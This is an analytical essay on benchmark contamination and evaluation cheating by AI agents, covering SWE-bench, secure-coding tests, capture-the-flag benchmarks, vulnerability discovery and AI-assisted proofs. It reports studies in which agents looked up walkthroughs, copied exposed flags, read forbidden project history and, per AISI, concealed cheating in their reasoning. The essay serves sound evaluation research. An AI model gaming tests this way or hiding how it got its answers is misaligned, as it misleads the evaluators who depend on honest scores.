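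Some of the faults raise scores, because tests that check too little can let an incomplete fix pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. Without those tasks, between 23% and 25% of the benchmark has faults that should make a correct fix fail, which puts the ceiling at 75% to 77%. Counting every faulty task might suggest a ceiling of about 70%, which Claude Mythos Preview had already passed with 77.8%.

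To reach 80.3%, a model must have passed at least 15% to 20% of the tasks with such faults. This is much less than the 76% that Opus 5 needed on SWE-bench Verified, so good guesses could more easily explain it. Both figures are minimums, calculated as if the models solved every other task. OpenAI did not review the 445 unflagged tasks in the same depth, and some of those may be broken too.

### Comparing scores on newer benchmarks

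The July system card allows a rough comparison between SWE-bench Pro and two newer benchmarks. DeepSWE is a set of 113 long tasks that its makers wrote from scratch to avoid contamination. FrontierCode, from the coding-agent company Cognition, uses tasks based on real pull requests, but the projects' maintainers set the grading criteria. The table gives scores in percent.

| Benchmark | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
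|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 79.2 | 80.0 | 64.6 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 (Main) | 53.4 | 53.5 | 47.5 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 68.8 | 69.7 | 72.7 |

On SWE-bench Pro, the Claude models lead GPT-5.6 Sol by about 15 points. On DeepSWE they are 3 or 4 points behind, a difference small enough to be chance with only 113 tasks. Greater exposure to SWE-bench Pro during training would produce this pattern, but so would a better fit with its style of task or with the unstated requirements in its tests. A company that compared these models on SWE-bench Pro alone would probably overestimate the difference between them. Both Claude models can still program, since they solved more than two thirds of DeepSWE's tasks, which were written from scratch.

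A benchmark built from new tasks can still have unfair tests. When Anthropic reviewed Fable 5.1's failures on DeepSWE, it found that the hidden tests often assumed a single reference solution and rejected equally valid ones. FrontierCode penalises any edit to a file outside the task's scope, even a helpful one. Fable 5.1's FrontierCode score fell at higher effort settings, partly because the model made more unrequested changes.

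Newer benchmarks also leave more room for improvement. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 led the new version with 45.5%, down from 54.6% on version 1.1, while Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 fell from 47.0% to 24.3%. The new version has larger tasks and stricter grading, so these drops alone don't show whether contamination inflated the earlier scores. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports a top score of 38.8%, by Fable 5.1, on tasks from private company code that isn't on the public internet. That test has only ten tasks, too few to estimate general coding ability very precisely.

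### Recalled fixes on a secure-coding test

Endor Labs, a security company, found more direct evidence of recall on its own benchmark, on which models repair known vulnerabilities in 200 real coding tasks. In *Claude Fable 5*, Compagna (2026) reports that Fable 5 produced working code in 59.8% of tasks but passed the security tests in only 19.0%. The company confirmed what it calls cheating in 38 tasks. In 33 of these, the model had recalled the published fix from its training data. In four it found a repaired copy of the code among the files it could access, and in one it read the project's history despite an instruction not to.

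Some of the recalled patches contain details that the model couldn't have worked out from the task. One patch to the numerical library NumPy matched the official fix character for character across 34 lines, including an idiosyncratic comment. Another, to an encryption library, included the vulnerability's CVE number, which appeared nowhere in the instructions or the code. Calling these cases "cheating" is imprecise, because a model can't forget what it learned in training when told to.

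Endor Labs deliberately keeps some tasks whose tests reject almost any honest fix, reasoning that a pass on one suggests the model recalled the fix. Five of the 33 recalled fixes were on such tasks. The same reasoning applies to the 82 flawed problems in SWE-bench Verified, but a pass is weaker evidence of recall if honest solutions pass more often.

The 38 cases don't show how much Fable 5's score was inflated, since the model might have solved some of those tasks without remembering the fix. But the 40-minute time limit worked against the model. Fifteen runs exceeded it, more than for any other combination of model and software that Endor Labs had tested, and most of those 15 runs failed.

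Fable 5 also solved four tasks that no previous system had solved, and Endor Labs judged these solutions probably genuine. Two of the patches resembled the official fixes closely enough that Compagna doesn't rule out recall. But for one of them, the trace shows the model choosing a size limit by following a similar rule elsewhere in the code and reasoning about how far compressed data can expand. The strongest case for a genuine solution involved Streamlit, a tool for building web apps. Its error messages repeated part of the requested address, which let attackers inject a script. Fable 5 removed the address from every error message, sent the details to a private log instead, and passed all three security tests.

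## Checking how security agents obtained their answers

A capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge hides a secret string, called the flag, in a vulnerable program, website or file. A script can score an answer by comparing it with the flag, which avoids a problem with SWE-bench, where hidden tests can reject a working solution because of a function's name. Challenges are plentiful because organisers hold hundreds of contests a year for human players. NYU CTF Bench collects challenges from contests between 2017 and 2023, and Cybench has 40 professional-level tasks from four competitions. AI developers often report scores on these benchmarks when they release a model.

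*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong et al., 2026) found that researchers now train agents on capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges too. Training that rewards every correct flag also rewards any shortcut the agent used to get it.

An agent that submits the right flag may have exploited the flaw, which is the skill the challenge is meant to test. It may also have found the flag exposed, remembered it from training, looked up a published solution, or guessed. The walkthrough searches that Hamin and Edelman reported came from the records of their agency, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI found that only o3 and GPT-5 had solved Cybench challenges by looking up walkthroughs, and that agents had also discovered a flag accidentally left in a configuration file. All 14 models that CAISI checked for guessing tried to guess a flag at least once, but none succeeded.

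### Old challenges and live contests

*CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) tested agents in five live contests in 2025. Nobody had published solutions to the challenges, so the agents could not remember or look up the answers. The study ran two agent programs, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER, each with GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and allowed up to three attempts at each challenge. On average, the agents solved 6.3% of the live challenges, compared with 14.4% of 180 challenges from NYU CTF Bench. All six combinations of agent and model did better on the NYU CTF Bench challenges.

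The live challenges may have been harder. Lee and colleagues call the two sets broadly comparable in difficulty, based on contest weights from the website CTFtime that averaged 39.6 for the live contests and 31.6 for the old ones. But each weight applies to a whole contest rather than to individual problems, and depends partly on who took part and how the community voted. The live contests' weights also varied widely, with three just under 25 and the other two at 55 and 69. In SekaiCTF, one of the two with the higher weights, only one of the six combinations earned a place in the rankings.

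Comparing old and new contests of similar weight would be fairer. The share of human teams that solved each challenge would be better still, because it could be used to adjust for difficulty, as contestants' scores can in a maths competition. Lee and colleagues accept that they can't separate difficulty from contamination and describe their evidence as suggestive.

They also built a version of D-CIPHER that could search the web. Its success rate on the old challenges was 24.07%, compared with 12.59% for the ordinary version. They counted 71 attempts in the logs to use published answers. The agent copied a flag in 63 of these and followed someone's written solution in the other eight. One agent downloaded the benchmark's software package, which contained every answer.

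The two success rates correspond to 130 and 68 solves out of 540, so web access added 62. That is close to the 63 copied flags, but several attempts may have been at the same challenge, and some searches may have helped legitimately by finding techniques, which human players also look up. The agent also had instructions to start every challenge with a web search, so the experiment doesn't show how often an agent would look for answers unprompted.

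He and colleagues wrongly list the 71 cases in a table as "memorization events", even though the agent found these answers during the test.

### When agents are free to search

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents look up answers without being told to search. They gave 22 models web access and 23 medium-difficulty Cybench challenges, and ran each model under three sets of instructions. One set had no rule against cheating, one told the model to solve the challenge legitimately, and the strictest listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. A judge model, a pattern-matching program and human reviewers checked the traces.

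With no rule, 78 of the models' 210 passes (37.1%) involved cheating, mostly by web search. Under the strictest rules, 11 of 185 passes did (5.9%). Both rates are far above the 0.3% that Hamin and Edelman reported for successful cheating on Cybench, partly because theirs is a share of all runs rather than of passes. The 78 passes are about 15% of all runs. Hamin and Edelman also tested mostly older models and counted only confirmed successes, whereas Kouremetis and colleagues counted any search for the answer, even one that found nothing.

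GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 had been looking up answers that they could mostly find for themselves. When the instructions told them to work legitimately, GPT-5.4 went from 10 passes, 2 of them clean, to 11 passes, 9 of them clean. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 19 passes, 8 of them clean, to 20 passes, all of them clean. Kouremetis and colleagues treat the cheated passes as inflation and say that GPT-5.4's original score was five times too high, but counting only its 2 clean passes understates what it could do legitimately.

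Across all the models, clean solves rose from 26.1% of runs with no rule to 34.4% under the strictest rules. The raw pass rate with no rule was 41.5%, which overstated what the models could solve cleanly by about 7 points. Comparing it with the clean solves in the same runs would exaggerate that gap to 15 points. On a few challenges, nearly all the passes relied on borrowed answers. Two of these challenges produced 17 passes with no rule, none of them clean, and only one clean solve under any instructions.

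### Telling a model not to use what it knows

A model can follow a rule against searching the web, but a rule against using what it learned in training is harder to follow. Lee and colleagues gave the ordinary D-CIPHER such a rule: "Do not use any pre-trained knowledge or direct information about this assignment." They tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same 180 old challenges. The two models solved 49 of a combined 360 without the instruction and 35 with it. Lee and colleagues suggest, based on this drop, that much of the original success came from contamination.

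If the two sets of results were independent samples, z, the difference divided by its standard error, would be about 1.6, short of the 1.96 needed at the usual 5% threshold. But the challenges were the same in both conditions, so a paired test is more appropriate. If b challenges went from solved to unsolved and c went the other way, then b − c = 14 and

z = (b − c) / √(b + c).

With 20 losses and 6 gains, z would be 2.7, but with 35 losses and 21 gains it would be only 1.9. Lee and colleagues don't report the numbers of losses and gains, so we can't tell from their totals whether the drop was due to chance.

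Even a real drop would be hard to interpret, because the instruction, taken literally, forbids using anything a model learned in training, including how encryption works. Lee and colleagues meant to allow general security knowledge, but a model trying to comply might have held back skills it was allowed to use. Researchers could test this by giving the same instruction in live contests, where any drop could not come from suppressing remembered solutions.

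Research on forecasting gives reason to doubt that models can set aside what they know. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, told nine models to use only knowledge from before January 2023 and asked them to predict later events. Some of the events had happened before the models' training cutoffs and others after. Human forecasters had found the two groups about equally hard, so a model that followed the instruction should have done about as well on one as on the other. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap in performance between the two groups.

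*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) found that three models behaved as if they had forgotten a later fact about 82.5% of the time when a question asked for it directly, but only 19.2% of the time when the fact merely influenced the answer. For example, a model whose knowledge supposedly ends in 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, not 2021, because it shouldn't know about the pandemic. Two reasoning models did much better on these indirect questions, at 48% to 72%. However, choosing the expected answer from two options doesn't prove that a model has stopped using what it knows. In Li and colleagues' forecasts, the reasoning models had larger gaps than the others.

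A hacking agent could probably obey Lee and colleagues' instruction well enough to avoid submitting a flag it remembers. Avoiding a remembered trick is harder, because the model may not be able to tell it from one it would have thought of anyway. Some of the 14 lost solves may therefore not have depended on memory, and some of the 35 that remained may have.

### Labelling the traces

Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, took a different approach in August. Instead of changing what the agent could use, they examined what it did. They ran D-CIPHER with six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 240 challenges from four benchmarks, for a total of 1,435 attempts. Their system, CTF-ABACUS, processes each trace as follows:

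1. It merges the records of the agent's planner and of the helpers that carry out the plan into one sequence of actions, each with what the agent observed afterwards.
2. A judge model labels each action with a phase of a security test, such as gathering information or exploitation, and with a specific technique.
3. The system finds where the flag first appeared and whether it came from the target, an outside source or the agent's own reasoning. It also identifies the first action that really exploited the target, if there was one.
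4. A flag that came from the target after an exploit counts as a genuine solve. If it came from the target without one, the label is "undemonstrated exploit". When a flag first appeared in the agent's reasoning, human reviewers decide how it got there.

The position of the flag is recorded, so only the exploit in the third step requires a judgement. Two judges from different companies, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, labelled every trace separately, so that a bias towards one company's models would show up as disagreement. The main results use Claude's labels. Security researchers then reviewed 92 traces without seeing the labels. They agreed with 93.5% of the "genuine solve" labels and 86.7% of the "undemonstrated exploit" labels.

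The judges worked without reference solutions. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that CAISI's AI reviewers often mistook legitimate CTF solutions for shortcuts, and were much more reliable when given the intended solution. Some of the undemonstrated exploits may likewise be legitimate solutions that took an unusual route.

The agents recovered 1,056 flags. The table shows where they came from, with some of the counts worked out from the published percentages.

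| Source of the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Target, after a demonstrated exploit | 770 | 72.9% |
| Derived in the agent's reasoning | 115 | 10.9% |
| Exposed in the test environment | 151 | 14.3% |
| Recalled from training | 9 | 0.9% |
| Looked up | 8 | 0.8% |
| Leaked, guessed or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

Between 62% and 87% of the flags followed a demonstrated exploit, depending on the benchmark. Counting only those flags lowered every model's score by 17.4% to 22.6%. These drops must be in percentage points, because the rejected flags make up 27% of the total.

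That rule is too strict as a measure of skill. In a cryptography challenge, for instance, an agent may work out the flag by reasoning alone. Human reviewers confirmed 115 such derivations. If they count as solves, the overall score falls by about 12 points rather than 21.

The strict rule also changed the order of the models. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.60 overall, where 1 would mean an identical order, and ranged from −0.06 to 0.88 on individual benchmarks. With only six models, a few close scores can produce large changes in rank. Differences between models explained almost none of the variation in the correction, and differences between benchmarks explained somewhat more. The results are therefore not evidence that any model is especially prone to shortcuts.

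Milner and colleagues also tried a simpler detector that finds the command that first revealed the flag and classifies it by keywords. It classified 29.0% of the recoveries without a demonstrated exploit as shortcuts, and 28.2% of those with one. Its F1 score was 0.28, whereas classifying every recovery as a shortcut would have scored about 0.43. The detector struggles because the same command can be a legitimate step or a shortcut. Listing the readable text in a program is a normal way to begin analysing it, but the list may happen to include the flag.

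### More exposed flags than remembered ones

Although many of these challenges had been public for years, the reviewers judged that only 9 of the 127 flags that first appeared in a model's reasoning were recalled, while 115 were derived. Among the shortcuts, 151 flags were exposed and 17 were recalled or looked up. Filtering the training data would therefore not prevent most of the shortcuts, which require repairs to the test environment.

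All six models in Milner and colleagues' study recovered the exposed flag in robust_cbc, a Cybench challenge, without carrying out the intended attack. Only six of the 65 valid runs by Kouremetis and colleagues passed, and no model solved the challenge cleanly. The exposed flag was probably specific to one copy of the environment rather than part of the challenge itself. This difference in set-up alone could lead two laboratories to report very different scores on the same challenge.

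Removing the faulty challenges would solve only part of the problem. Of the 196 challenges that at least one model solved, about 5% had no properly supported solve, even when derivations counted as support. On another 33%, some models earned the flag and others took a shortcut.

Agents also seem more likely to recall or look up answers when their environment is broken. In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro repeatedly failed to download the program it was supposed to examine, then described the challenge as "well-known" and produced the flag from memory. In another, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the target and found the organisers' published solution instead. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a similar case of an especially persistent attempt to cheat on a task that a configuration error had made impossible.

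### What a trace leaves out

CTF-ABACUS can detect a remembered flag but not a remembered solution. If an agent recalls a published write-up, repeats its steps against the target and reads the flag, the run is labelled a "genuine solve". Such a run is evidence that the agent can operate the tools. But much of the difficulty of a CTF is finding the flaw, and the trace may look the same whether the agent worked that out or remembered it. The nine recalled flags are therefore a minimum count of the solves that memory influenced, and nobody knows how many of the 770 demonstrated exploits began with a remembered idea.

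An agent's written reasoning won't necessarily reveal how it obtained its answer. When Li and colleagues tested reasoning models on forecasting, the reasoning contained no forbidden information for 98.8% of forecasts, yet that information still improved the models' accuracy. AISI found that models often didn't mention cheating in their reasoning, and when asked afterwards, they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. AISI didn't have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

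The label "derived" has a related weakness, because a model could write a plausible derivation for a flag it already knew. Reviewers can reduce this risk by repeating the calculation. If the steps turn the encrypted text into the flag, the solution works, though the model may still have remembered which method to use.

An audit can also make an agent look less able than it is. When a flag is in an open file, an agent that reads it has no reason to attempt the exploit, so the trace doesn't show whether it could have succeeded. The fair test is to remove the exposed flag and rerun the challenge. When GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 were told to work legitimately, they solved many more challenges cleanly, which no audit of their earlier traces could have predicted.

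Evaluators could detect remembered methods by changing a challenge so that the published trick no longer works but another attack of similar difficulty does. They could also audit traces from live contests, where the agent has no earlier solution to remember. Lee and colleagues recorded their agents' runs in five such contests, but all the cheating cases they describe came from the old benchmark.

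## Results that could not have been in the training data

If a model proves a theorem that was still open when its training ended, or finds a security flaw that nobody had reported, it did not copy the answer from its training data. This check works even if the training data are secret and the model has memorised many benchmarks.

The result has to be correct and new. A proof-checking program, or someone other than the model's developer, should confirm that it is correct. Establishing that it is new usually requires a search of earlier work.

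A discovery doesn't show how often the model succeeds. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 1% of its attempts and a checker discards the failures. In 500 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%. The published result would look just like one from a model that succeeds every time. A discovery also doesn't show how wide a range of problems the model can solve, or how much of the work was done by people or other software.

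### Unknown flaws in real software

Korda and Evron (2026) argue in *OpenAnt* that standard security benchmarks are probably contaminated, so evaluators should test systems by having them look for unknown flaws in real projects. A model can't recall a flaw that nobody has described, even if it was trained on the code. Korda and Evron add that the code may not be in the training data, though the code for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library that they tested, almost certainly is.

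The fullest review of such discoveries is by Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, whose authors work at NIST, Université Grenoble Alpes and the University of Maryland. It rates what AI systems had done on real software by November 2026, using this scale of autonomy:

| Level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| A0 | Nothing |
| A1 | Advises a person, who performs every action |
| A2 | Carries out specific steps that a person sets |
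| A3 | Plans and runs the task, but a person prepares each target or helps when it gets stuck |
| A4 | Completes the task on a given target without human help |
| A5 | Also chooses its own targets and works across many of them for long periods |

Correctness is the share of a system's results that pass review by a maintainer, vendor or independent reviewer. At C0 most results fail, and at C1 most pass. At C2 they pass as often as an expert's, or about 90% of the time if no expert rate is known. C3 means expert correctness on code that specialists had already examined for years. A level of autonomy counts only if the results reach at least C1.

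Evidence is graded E1 if it comes only from the system's builder, E2 if the report includes details that others can check, and E3 if an independent party has confirmed it. Results from capture-the-flag exercises and other tests on purpose-built targets count only as supporting evidence.

By these standards, agents had found, validated and patched real vulnerabilities without human help (A4) by October 2025. Validating a vulnerability means showing it is real, usually by triggering it. By June 2025, companies that take reports through the website HackerOne had judged 72% of 886 closed reports from an agent called XBOW to be genuine. By October, Google's CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects. If we leave out evidence that comes only from builders, the date for discovery and validation moves from June to August 2025, and the date at which agents could reliably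 check their own patches moves almost a year later, to September 2026.

Later results were stronger. Independent firms assessed 1,752 of Claude Mythos Preview's findings and confirmed 90.6% of them. But all these rates measure precision. We can't tell what share of the flaws in real software the agents find, because nobody knows how many there are.

The ratings depend heavily on AI, because Claude models scored most of the evidence before two of the authors reviewed it. When the authors first rated 16 combinations of task and access level themselves, they agreed with the AI on the level of autonomy in only 10. After they spelled out their scoring rules and the AI rescored everything, they agreed on 15, but this time they were reviewing the AI's answers rather than rating the combinations themselves.

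From January to October 2026, 89,749 new CVE records were published, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. In each quarter of 2026, only 2.4% to 2.8% of the records list an AI system as the finder. Most list no tool, so AI's true share is unknown and could be far larger.

The time taken to fix flaws did not noticeably change. In a sample of advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes flaws on to vendors, the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026. Attacks did not noticeably speed up either. For flaws that the US government listed as exploited within 90 days of their CVE record, the median delay before listing was 2 to 5 days every year from 2022. Lbath and colleagues suggest that defenders may have kept up with more findings, or that attackers may not yet use these systems at scale. Under either explanation, the flat attack times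 are not evidence against the discoveries.

### What it means to be told where to look

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including a 17-year-old one in the operating system FreeBSD and a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort tested whether small, cheap models could find those two flaws. Fort's company, AISLE, has its own bug-finding system.

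Fort gave eight models the function that contained each flaw, with notes on how it fitted into the program. All eight found the FreeBSD flaw, but only one worked out the full OpenBSD flaw. After a reader objected, Fort gave six of the models the repaired FreeBSD function, three times each. Only one model called it safe every time, and three called it vulnerable every time. Those three gave the same verdict on the flawed and the repaired code, so their success on the flawed version is very weak evidence of skill.

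*Needles and haystacks* (2026), from the security company Semgrep, measured how much narrowing the location helps models find flaws. Models looked for the same flaws in either the whole file or just the relevant function. A model that sees only one function can easily name the right one, so for FreeBSD the table counts the runs, out of eight, in which the model's main finding also included the rounding step involved in the flaw.

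| Model | Whole file | Function only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0 | 6 |

Claude did mention the right function in seven of its whole-file runs, but only after reporting a different bug first.

A model that is told where to look doesn't have to search, so it has far fewer chances to raise a false alarm. OpenSSL has 15,232 functions, and Korda and Evron's software narrows these to 390 that outside input can reach. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading general-purpose models wrongly flagged between 15% and 46% of safe functions. At those rates, a model would raise roughly 60 to 180 false alarms on 390 safe functions. These rates are only a rough guide, because the study comes from a company whose own specialised model did better, and because labels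 in datasets of single functions are often unreliable.

Fort's experiment therefore supports the claim that small models can analyse some flaws once they have the right code but, as Fort himself says, it doesn't show that the models could have discovered those flaws. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* goes further and says that the models also received descriptions of what to look for.

Models other than Mythos Preview may also be able to make such discoveries, because other software can do much of the searching. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes a workflow that reproduced Mythos Preview's findings and found new flaws, using Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight model GLM 5.1. Those discoveries are evidence about the model and the workflow together.

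The same model can find or miss a flaw depending on how the test is set up. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that the company Vidoc got Claude Opus 4.6 to reproduce the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs. In Semgrep's whole-file test, Opus 4.6 missed it in all eight runs.

Measuring how often a model succeeds requires a fixed list of targets and a record of the failures. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues (2026) gave six models the full code of four WordPress plugins with recently published flaws. Each model made 60 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 found the known flaw in 63% of them, and Qwen 3.5 in 35%. All six models missed the same plugin's flaw in every attempt, so none could score above 75%. With only four flaws, the rates depend heavily on which ones the researchers chose.

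That design also brings back the risk of contamination, because the answers were public. In preliminary tests, some agents found the published reports online, and the researchers had to tell them not to browse.

### Erdős problems with forgotten solutions

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom tracks on a website. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Weil deleted the post after Bloom called it "a dramatic misrepresentation". On Bloom's site, "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found papers that already contained solutions.

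Finding a forgotten paper is useful, and hard enough that Bloom had not done it. But it shows skill at searching the literature, not the skill at proving theorems that the announcement implied. A proof checker would not have caught the mistake, because it checks whether a proof is valid, not whether it is new.

Separating the two kinds of case takes a search for earlier work, which should include:

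1. the exact statement, in every language and under every name that mathematicians have used for it;
2. more general theorems that would imply it;
3. papers whose authors proved it in passing, perhaps without knowing that it was an Erdős problem;
4. specialists in the field, who may know of unpublished arguments.

If the search finds an earlier proof, the model may have seen it in training, so the result is no longer clear evidence of capability, even if the model's argument looks different. If the search finds nothing, the strength of the evidence depends on how thorough the search was.

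A problem that a model has "solved" is more likely than a typical open problem to have a forgotten solution, because such a solution makes the model's task easier. Suppose that 20% of the problems on a list have one. The model produces a correct answer to half of those, by recall or by searching, and to 5% of the others. Before anyone searches the literature, the chance that a solved problem had a forgotten solution is

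(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 71%.

If a search that would find 80% of forgotten solutions finds nothing, the chance falls to 33%. If the search would find 95% of them, the chance falls to 11%. These rates are invented, but they show why a quick search isn't enough for an obscure problem. Generations of specialists have in effect already done the search for a famous problem.

### Open problems that AI solved in 2026

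AI systems solved many open problems in 2026, often with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* described an agent that solved nine open Erdős problems and proved 44 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences, for hundreds of dollars per problem (The Brief, 2026). In August, OpenAI published ten results on problems that had been open for at least a decade, each with a Lean proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*.

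In September, an OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down, settling one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that mathematicians had been exchanging rumours about the proof's origins, and that OpenAI denied all the allegations. Searching published papers cannot settle such a dispute, because a model can also draw on unpublished work if someone gives it access.

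OpenAI released 722 more papers on October 6. The models worked for an average of three hours on each result, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). A collection this large is better evidence of breadth than any single theorem, but calculating a success rate would also require the number of problems the models failed to solve.

When a paper is described as "checked in Lean", the computer may not have checked its main claim. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard writes that OpenAI has retracted three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error. In a passage of the post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), he adds that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but its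 Lean code proves only a corollary, and OpenAI had not claimed otherwise.

A valid Lean proof can also differ from the accompanying written proof. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, describes a paper that finds such a mismatch in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. The Lean proof establishes the theorem, but not that the written argument is sound.

### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

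The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which begins as the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and extends to complex numbers for which the sum has no finite value. The hypothesis says that if ζ(s) = 0, then either s is one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, or its real part is exactly ½. Its truth gives tight limits on how irregularly the prime numbers are spread.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean code, with no version for people to read. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. They used four criteria from Buzzard's post:

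1. The formal statement has to mean what mathematicians take it to mean. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted.
2. The code has to compile. Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The code has to prove that statement and not an altered one. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the one in Mathlib.
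4. The proof must not exploit a fault in Lean itself. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof. Two of these come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) gives more detail on the third point. All 8,322 Mathlib files were identical, byte for byte, to the official copies, so nobody had changed a definition to make the theorem easier to prove. The proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, repeated the main checks on computers at the University of Waterloo and found no errors.

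Claude can't have copied the complete proof from published work, because no such proof existed. The nearest candidate was a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. It became public only on the day of Alpöge's announcement, takes a different approach and has several problems. Claude's proof uses many published theorems, as any mathematician's would, but recalling them does not make the result an artefact of the training data.

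It is harder to say how much Claude contributed. Alpöge guided it for months, and says he chose the direction but Claude far outpaced him near the end. His account is the main evidence for this, and the Lean checks can't test it. Torres reports that most of OpenAI's October results, by contrast, came from a single prompt. They are better evidence of what a model can do alone, while the Riemann proof is better evidence of how hard a problem an expert and a model can solve together.

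Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that earlier successes might have come from picking famous problems that happened to be easier for AI. That objection applies less to the Riemann hypothesis because people had named it in advance as a test. But success on one problem is little evidence of how often Claude would succeed on others.

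### Forecasting events that have not happened

Forecasting contests use questions whose answers do not yet exist, so the answers cannot be in any training data. Contests also count failed forecasts, whereas a single discovery does not show how many other attempts failed. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, 2026) reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots on questions from May to August, with the professionals ahead by 0.26 points per question. The gap was about as small in the spring, but had been 20 points a year before that.

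### How a model can have the skill and an inflated score

A model can show signs of contamination and still make discoveries. Mythos Preview showed signs of having memorised fixes in SWE-bench Verified, but it also found vulnerabilities that nobody had reported. The model in the first section's worked example scored 69% but solved only 60% of new problems, and such a model could still make many discoveries. Dismissing its score and concluding that it had no skill would be an error of 60 points, compared with 9 points for taking the 69% at face value.

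How researchers collect results also explains some of the contrast. A benchmark usually averages over every attempt, while a discovery requires only one success that passes a check. A model that wrongly flags a third of safe functions would do badly on a test that requires an immediate verdict. If the same model can run the program and try to trigger each suspected flaw, it can discard most of its false alarms and report the few real flaws.

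For the same reason, a discovery doesn't show that a benchmark score reflects capability. We can't infer from Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis how many of the SWE-bench fixes it had memorized.
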